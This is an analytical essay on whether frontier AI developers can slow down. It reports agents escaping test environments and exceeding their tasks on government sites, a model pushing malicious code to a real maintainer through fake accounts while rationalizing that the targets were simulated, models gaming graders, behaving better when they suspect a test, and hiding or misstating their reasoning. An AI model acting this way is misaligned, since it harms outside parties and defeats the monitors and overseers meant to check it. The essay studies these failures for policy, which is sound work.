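OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar escape clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

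Google's rule is looser because it lets the company match other companies' security instead of exceeding it. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google also said that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Such clauses make sense for a single decision, but if every company has one, the least careful company can pull everyone else's standards down toward its own. OpenAI's conditions would at least keep standards from falling indefinitely, because a company that followed them could never become less careful than its least careful competitor.

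The clauses also give companies an incentive to think badly of their rivals' safeguards. OpenAI must announce a change, which limits this because outsiders can challenge its reasons.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses in the summer and fall of 2026 are the best evidence against a simple reading of the race model. The company stopped some of its most valuable work even though rivals were close behind.

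| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 18 | September 25 |
| Reason | The Hugging Face attack and signs that Astra had reached Critical | New incidents with agents exceeding their instructions or limits |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and tool use of the latest generation of models |
| Duration | Two weeks, longer for some work | Until OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards |
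| Known costs | Delays to research, and extra computing power for monitoring | An abandoned training run |

In the first pause, right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier model runs in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave staff time to attack their own defenses and extend the monitoring. A significant amount of work on Astra was still on hold when OpenAI announced these measures. Safety and alignment research moved to the new, more secure systems first.

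On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out a Critical level of danger in Astra. OpenAI's framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the White House it would delay the release. OpenAI released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the announcement.

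The second pause came three weeks later. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one case, agents found keys that gave access to government data at the Department of Education, although they gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked to. A more recent escape from a test environment also contributed to the pause. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

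The public barely noticed any loss of service during either pause. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers kept running during the second. OpenAI decided not to restart the training run that had produced the escape and planned a new run with more measures to keep the model from exceeding its task.

OpenAI has not quantified what it lost by slowing down. It wrote of "great cost and delays" in August and later said the September pause had hurt its competitive position. Yet it released a newer flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before the end of November, and its internal research kept speeding up. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. By early September, OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1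 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. Pausing one stage of training therefore slows a developer much less than the word "pause" suggests.

#### What rivals did meanwhile

Anthropic did not match the August pause. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require one, Axios reported the next day. That was a bold claim given its own incidents. After reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had got out of test environments run by an outside partner. Two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic warned them.

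Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, freezing the setup of some reinforcement learning environments, and pausing nonessential training. In November the company went further, holding back new releases and delaying its next big training run. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

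Anthropic neither stopped alongside OpenAI nor used OpenAI's pause to race ahead unchanged. The model includes only one kind of failure, a final disaster, but real companies also suffer smaller ones. An AI that attacks another business can bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, which gives its developer a selfish reason to slow down.

This explains why a company might stop after its own agents cause trouble, even in a close race. It is weaker evidence that a company would stop for a danger nobody has seen yet, or stop long enough for a competitor to overtake it. OpenAI's slowdown on Astra is the better precedent for that, because the company acted on test results and a rule it had written in advance.

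### Investors and the stock market

Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq in November. Investors can push a developer to move faster without mentioning safety. A high share price makes it cheaper to raise money for chips and easier to attract staff who are paid partly in shares, and a long delay puts both at risk.

Anthropic also faced more direct pressure. Before its listing, some investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI, according to a report by The Information cited by Axios, though another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. Outside critics pushed in the opposite direction. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered at Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center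 for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

The rise in Anthropic's shares on the day Amodei announced the training delay doesn't show how much pressure investors will apply later. They may have thought a six-week delay was worth it to reduce the risk of a damaging incident, and they have not yet had to respond to a delay that lets a competitor take Anthropic's customers.

A listing can also help safety in one respect. Public companies must tell investors about important risks and can face legal action for misleading them. Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, a fact that a private company could more easily have kept to itself.

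### The Pentagon as a customer

Governments are customers as well as regulators, and a large customer can punish a developer for setting conditions. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military wouldn't use the company's model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

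Anthropic went to court with mixed results. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested the rehearing on October 13. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

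The judges in the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that can change its tools during an operation. However, developers need the same ability to correct a model that turns out to be dangerous. If governments buy only from companies that give up that control, developers that keep this basic safeguard will lose government sales.

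The dispute was over how the military could use Claude, not how carefully Anthropic trained it, so it is weak evidence of what the government would do to a company that delayed a model for safety. But it shows that a developer can keep a condition on how its model is used and suffer for it. Anthropic's main rivals were also seeking defense work, so the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers.

In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 on national security grounds, but in September Trump said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". A company that slows down on its own can't count on the government to hold back its competitors.

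### The employees' statement

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement with 1,386 signatures, employees of the frontier companies warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They said that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately pace the whole frontier.

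The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They wanted society to have the option of slowing down, much as MIRI wants countries to build an off switch before they agree to use it, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Research leaders at rival companies signed, including Pachocki of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Shengjia Zhao of Meta. So did the chief executives Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Another signatory wrote that the effort would work only if it was international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

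The statement is strong evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure that Armstrong and colleagues described. But it is also convenient for executives, who can tell their staff and the public that they would like to slow down while continuing as before. John Schulman, Thinking Machines' chief scientist, avoided this by urging companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. OpenAI's pauses weeks later showed that a company can do more alone than the statement implies.

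### Where competition has improved safety

Competition can spread good practices as well as bad ones. Amodei's race to the top depends on this, and there is some evidence for it beyond his account. After Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, sixteen companies promised in 2024 to publish their own, and METR records that four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one. Political pressure probably contributed, since the companies made the promise at a government summit, but no developer wanted to be the only one without a policy.

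Embedded evaluators may follow the same path. Anthropic now has staff from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture working inside the company. Amodei writes that the White House has since published an accord advocating similar steps across the industry. It's too early to tell whether Anthropic's competitors will give evaluators the same access.

Customers seem to give developers the most reason to fix faults that customers can see. Businesses won't pay for an agent that cheats on its tasks or destroys their data, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell agents to businesses, can profit from making their agents reliable. On Gray Swan's test, their newest models cheated far less than most others. This fits the version of the race model in which customers repay part of the cost of precautions, though the developers may also have made these improvements for other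 reasons.

Cases in which competition made a developer accept a long delay are much harder to find. A company that publishes a policy or hosts evaluators spends some money and accepts some embarrassment, but it can keep training at full speed, so a rival can do the same without falling behind. If one company announces a six-month pause, its competitors gain more by continuing than by pausing too, unless they expect customers, investors or a government to punish them for continuing.

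## Whether safety methods are keeping up with capabilities

A slowdown is worth its cost only if developers can use the time to make AI safer, and supporters of the different plans expect very different results from that work:

- If safety methods improve as fast as the models, developers can reasonably keep building in steps, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind want to.
- If the methods are behind but would catch up with another year or two of work, Dario Amodei's case for pacing is sound.
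- If no work that anyone can foresee would be enough, only a halt will do.

It's hard to tell which of these is true, partly because researchers can estimate that one model handles tasks twice as long as another can, but have no unit for comparing how well aligned the two models are.

### How fast capabilities are growing

METR's main unit is the time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes over each task. It then has the model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

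Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Suppose h is 27 hours and b is 1, an invented value. The model then reaches 80% success only on tasks that take people less than seven hours, and 90% only on tasks that take three hours or less. So a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that anyone can safely leave the model alone with a 27-hour job.

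*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year. From 2019 through 2025, they doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

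The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

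Measurement is also getting harder because the tests are becoming too easy for the models. In March, METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At today's doubling time, that interval covers 13 months of progress. Longer tasks would help but are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people complete every task would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

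AI is also speeding up the research that produces the next models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of progress there has roughly doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

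Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, calculated how much AI must be helping the researchers. The argument in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes like this:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power still grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times.
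2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the output with the same experiments takes nine times as much work, because the output grows with the square root of the work. The range is therefore four to nine times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the help from AI has to keep growing. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times.

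Anthropic's staff informally estimate the figure at about 12, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. If the acceleration compounds, what Cotra calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks such extrapolations are badly wrong. He compares them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. He criticizes extrapolations from benchmark scores more than METR's own measurements, and AI can speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks. But his figures are a good reason to doubt that models can already manage long projects alone. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics,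 where a computer can check the answer.

### Models behave better but are harder to read

The model's written reasoning has been developers' most useful safety tool, but it is becoming less reliable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI, which has little reason to exaggerate such a fault in its flagship product, also reported that Astra can do far more tasks without writing down any reasoning.

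The second finding weakens an argument from Google DeepMind's safety team that models will write out their steps on hard tasks because they can't succeed otherwise. This protects people only while dangerous tasks require written steps, and Astra needs them for fewer of those tasks. Google has a milder version of the problem. It described the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models" to monitor, but still legible and informative.

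Meanwhile, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seldom cheat on Gray Swan's tests, and OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. Training seems to be improving models' behavior while developers lose some of their ability to check the reasons for it. A British study published in October gives reasons not to rely on behavior in tests, which makes that loss more serious.

### The AI Security Institute's study

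In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. It left internet access on and switched some safety filters off to see what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

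In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) confirms that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it sincerely believed this, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run from just before the attack. They took the summary the model was using to track its work and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. Then they let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet access. Separately, they asked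 it whether an attack would do harm.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16, it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, this mismatch between answers and behavior was clear in only three models. Only 11–57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

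Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but plenty of human programmers have such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found pointed to the maintainer being simulated. This is a problem for monitoring because a monitor may accept the model's excuse. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed similar behavior in one of the company's own incidents for that reason.

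The replays all started from one run, and an instruction in a summary carries less weight than one from a user. Still, the study is strong evidence that a model's answer about what it should do can be a poor guide to what it will do during a long, difficult task.

Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they more often realize they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may explain part of the improvement, since Opus 5.5 more often wrote that it might be in an alignment test, and models that write this generally don't attack. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognized the simulation too often.

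If a model behaves well when it suspects a test, evaluators learn little about how it behaves otherwise, but bad behavior is still informative. AISI recommends that evaluators take bad behavior seriously even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 is a good example of why, since it said this when its target was real.

### Can AI speed up alignment research?

If AI doubles the pace of capabilities research, safety research can keep up only if AI helps with it too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that it can. The experiment covered ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out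 of a small model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents never saw the test questions, and the experimenters kept one test hidden from them completely.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The best methods also reduced all ten faults on the hidden tests and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

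Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers couldn't test an idea and then improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. Agents also cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. The experimenters excluded the cases they caught.

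People had chosen the faults and the tests in advance, though, and AI is much worse at choosing them. In METR's November study, models tried to design new evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people are still pivotal in coming up with benchmark ideas and that current research agents are not good enough at finding where an experiment has been gamed.

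This may produce an imbalance, because AI can quickly reduce faults that people already know how to measure, but nobody has a good test for the most worrying ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a program in which each generation of AI helps align the next, and people use the results to estimate the chance that the new model is scheming. The program works only if the first AI isn't scheming, a familiar problem with relying on AI to align AI. Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly to avoid that problem, so their success does little to solve it.

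### What an extra year or two would buy

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk because today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He also thinks the public needs time to decide how to use the technology. How much the extra time would help depends on the problem:

| Problem | What people could do with the time | Evidence that it would help |
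|---|---|---|
| Agents escaping from tests | Isolate test systems, monitor every run and respond faster | Good; this is mostly ordinary security work, and AISI and OpenAI tightened their procedures within months |
| Faults that tests can measure | Train them out and check with hidden tests | Good for small models |
| Models recognizing tests | Build more realistic tests and study models in real use | Weak; AISI's simulations did not convince Astra |
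| Unreadable reasoning | Design models whose reasoning stays readable, or read their internal activity | Mixed; the newest models are harder to read |
| Controlling AI far smarter than people | Develop new theory and methods | None yet |

The evidence is strongest for the first two problems, which probably need the least extra time. Amodei's claim depends mostly on the other three, where he could be right but has no results to support him. Chen's experiment shows that at least some alignment research can continue while capabilities stand still, because its agents ran on a model that Anthropic has already surpassed. This gives Amodei a reply to the objection that researchers would have to keep building stronger models to make progress.

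In Nick Bostrom's launch model, much depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work halves it every year, it falls to 5% after two years. If safety work cuts it by only a tenth each year, it falls to about 16%, which few people would call a great reduction. Nobody has measured the real rate, so the claim of a great reduction is an informed guess.

Getting the extra time could also take a much sharper slowdown than Amodei's phrase suggests. If critical capabilities are T months away at full speed and developers work at a fraction s of that speed, they gain T ÷ s − T months. With a year to go, working at half speed gains them a year. With six months to go, they would have to slow to a third of full speed to gain one year and to a fifth to gain two. Anthropic's six-week training delay and a two-week pause at OpenAI are both much shorter than that.

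### What informed people think

Some of the most pessimistic judgments come from people with access to unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report from November 24 (Mills, 2026), draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. They also said that the models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others think the companies should stop training new models.

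One option under discussion is for companies to keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. Anthropic's answer is fair, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In the replies as Mills reports them, neither company disputes that the models are hard to control.

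The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of the staff at two large companies. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Even so, the report fits what OpenAI has published about Astra, and some employees have given similar warnings under their own names.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, went further at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Others can't check his judgment that the risk is high, but there is some evidence for the gaming he describes, since agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a grader worked. If a takeover could come within three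 years, a plan that needs two years for safety research would also have little room for error.

Rohin Shah, who doubts that AI will have catastrophic goals by default, is much less worried, and Amodei still expects good choices to make the risk very small. Naam's figures are reassuring for a different reason, because researchers have more time to work if AI is still far from running long projects by itself. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised that METR's models fell short on open-ended tasks, though he thinks much more work is needed to understand why.

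People who agree with Shah can take the newest models' good behavior as a sign that developers find faults and train them out, while people who agree with Christiano can suspect that the models have learned what graders look for. To settle the question, researchers would need tests that a model can't tell from real work, and AISI could not yet make its replays realistic enough for Astra to mistake them for real work.

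## Whether a slower pace can be agreed and checked

On September 12, 2026, leaders of four rival AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk quoted the essay and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis wrote more cautiously that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through.

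Only Amodei had endorsed a plan. Musk's three words did not commit his company to anything, Altman accepted the aim, and Hassabis accepted the direction. Within days Altman also called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The four had not agreed on how much to slow development, who would measure the slowdown, or what would happen to a company that did not slow down.

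Altman and Amodei may not have meant the same thing by "slower". ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring have significant costs. In that sense, a company slows down whenever it does its safety work properly. Amodei wants that too, but he also wants companies to agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Checking such limits would involve measuring how quickly the models improve, as well as seeing whether each company did its safety work.

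Not everyone in the industry agreed. Mark Zuckerberg objected to a coordinated slowdown. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind thought Amodei's idea worth considering, but 凤凰网 reports that he said the companies had to discuss seriously how to carry it out. David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

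Both companies slowed some of their work that fall, but each acted alone. In October, Altman explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported this and predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to pace AI, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on how. The article's subtitle was "How Smart Is Too Smart?", and OpenAI still had no figure for that when it called for limits on superintelligence at the end of November.

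### Three institutions

Amodei, Hassabis and Altman each want a different institution to make these decisions:

| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | A federal agency like the one that regulates aircraft | A US-led standards body that the industry pays for | A US-led international forum, alongside national rules |
| Who decides | The government, after independent tests | The body, under federal oversight | Governments, by agreement |
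| What triggers action | A model above a computing threshold poses an unacceptable risk | A frontier model is due for release, or the industry needs to slow down | Shared measures of capability and risk, with no level set |
| If a company refuses | The government blocks or reverses the release | Depends on what powers the law gives the body | Depends on the company's own government |

Amodei described his proposed agency in June. Testers would examine each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. They could work for the agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The agency could block a model only because of those four dangers, and Amodei wants protection against political favoritism. Without it, the agency could block a model because the president dislikes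 the company that made it. He has good reason to worry about that, since the Pentagon had already punished Anthropic for setting conditions on how the military could use Claude.

Hassabis proposes an AI body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American brokerages. FINRA's members fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI body would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. Such a body could probably hire experts faster and pay them better than a government department, which matters because AI companies offer very high salaries.

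However, FINRA can discipline brokerages because federal law requires nearly all that deal with the public to join, so a firm it expels loses most of its business. Without a similar law, an AI company that disliked a decision could leave. FINRA also has thousands of members, whereas a frontier AI body would depend on fees from a handful of companies and might hesitate to stop the largest one from releasing its main product. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026) covers the same proposal.

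Altman's forum is the least developed of the three. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would push for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". A forum could include countries whose developers American agencies can't regulate. But it couldn't fine anyone or stop a training run, so each government would have to enforce the forum's decisions on its own companies. Lehane also called for mandatory safety requirements in the United States, which the American government could enforce.

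The three ideas are compatible. A standards body could write the tests, an agency could enforce them, and a forum could persuade other countries to adopt them. If only one gets built, Amodei's agency seems the most useful, because only his proposal clearly specifies what happens to a company that refuses to comply.

### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Sacks accuses the biggest companies of regulatory capture, saying they want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. Karpf, who distrusts the companies for other reasons, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down.

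The charge is partly right, because compliance costs take up a larger share of a small company's budget. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 4% of a $500 million one.

Amodei would reply that his testing rule applies only above a threshold of computing power, which most startups never reach. A speed limit on only the frontier companies would even help those behind them catch up. This is a good answer for small companies that use or adapt AI, but a weaker one for a newcomer about to become a serious competitor, which would cross the threshold just when a delay would hurt it most. The charge is most convincing against an industry-funded body, where the leading companies might help write the rules. A rule can also benefit Anthropic and still be necessary, so critics need to show that the rule is bad as well as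 convenient for Anthropic.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, and could notice things that no outside test can detect, such as a monitor that nobody switched on, an alarm that staff dismissed, or a powerful model that the company is using internally before the public knows it exists. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI failed to switch on a monitor and its staff dismissed an alarm.

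Anthropic's arrangement with its embedded evaluators is only a few months old, so METR's October review of the pace of research at Anthropic and the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack give a better idea of what reviewers can learn from inside access. In both cases the reviewers learned far more than they could have from public information, but the company kept some control over what they examined or published.

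Evaluators would miss a project in a building or part of the network they never see. They also depend on employees being willing to talk, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may discourage employees from doing so. Like the Hugging Face investigators, evaluators will need AI to read most of the records, and they may have to trust a model made by the company they are checking.

### Shared capability measures

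If companies agree to limit how fast their models improve, they need a common way to measure improvement. OpenAI wants shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, and Jakub Pachocki's prediction scores are one candidate. Such measures could show when a company's new model improves on its last one by much more than the agreement allows.

Current measures may be too imprecise to check whether companies are keeping to an agreed slowdown. Suppose companies agreed to halve the present rate of progress, so that METR's time horizons doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6. After a year, a company that kept the agreement would have a horizon about three times as long as before. One that ignored it would have a horizon ten times as long, exceeding the limit by a factor of about three. But METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in March ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of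 twelve. With that much uncertainty, a company could break the agreement for a year without any one test proving it. Repeated tests on newer, harder tasks should do better.

Shared tests also measure only the models that a company submits, so a company could withhold its best model or submit a deliberately weakened version. The model might also recognize the test and behave differently, as GPT-6 Astra did in the AI Security Institute's simulations.

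### Incident reporting

Amodei and OpenAI both want rules that require companies to report safety incidents. Reports would help most with failures that happen at several companies, since each could fix the fault before it caused more harm. Companies would have had several incidents to report in 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from tests and broke into other organizations' systems, and notes that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents.

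A company can report only what it notices, and OpenAI took days to realize that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Incident reports also come after the damage. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times investigation that found OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A rule that covered only incidents would not have required OpenAI to report those warnings.

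Heavy penalties could make the problem worse by giving companies a reason not to look for incidents. American aviation partly solves this with a confidential system, run by NASA, through which pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes and get some protection from punishment. An AI version could reward prompt reports in the same way and reserve severe penalties for companies that hide an incident.

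But none of this measures speed. A company could report every incident honestly and still develop AI as fast as possible.

### Monitoring computing power

Monitoring chips is the only one of the four methods that could work, at least partly, without a company's cooperation. Large data centers are visible from space and use as much electricity as a city. An inspector who knows what is inside can estimate the size of a training run:

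Total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A company running 100,000 chips for 90 days, each at 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. It could reach the same total with half the chips in 180 days, so an inspector has to know how long the chips ran as well as how many there are.

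Export controls could make chips easier to trace. Amodei supports three bills on the subject, and so does Mowshowitz, from what he knows of them. One is the Chip Security Act, which, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are.

Inspectors would still struggle to tell what the chips are being used for. Research by AI agents could speed up AI development, but a data center running those agents could look much like one answering customers' questions. A fixed cap on computing power would also allow more capable models every year as algorithms improved, unless regulators kept lowering it. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, a developer that needs 3 × 10^26 operations this year will need only 10^26 next year.

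The four methods cover some of one another's gaps. Evaluators might miss a secret training run, but it would still need chips and electricity. A breakthrough in algorithms would be invisible to chip inspectors but hard to hide from people who work in the same office as the researchers. If a country admits no evaluators and shares no test results, only the chips can be checked.

### Competition law

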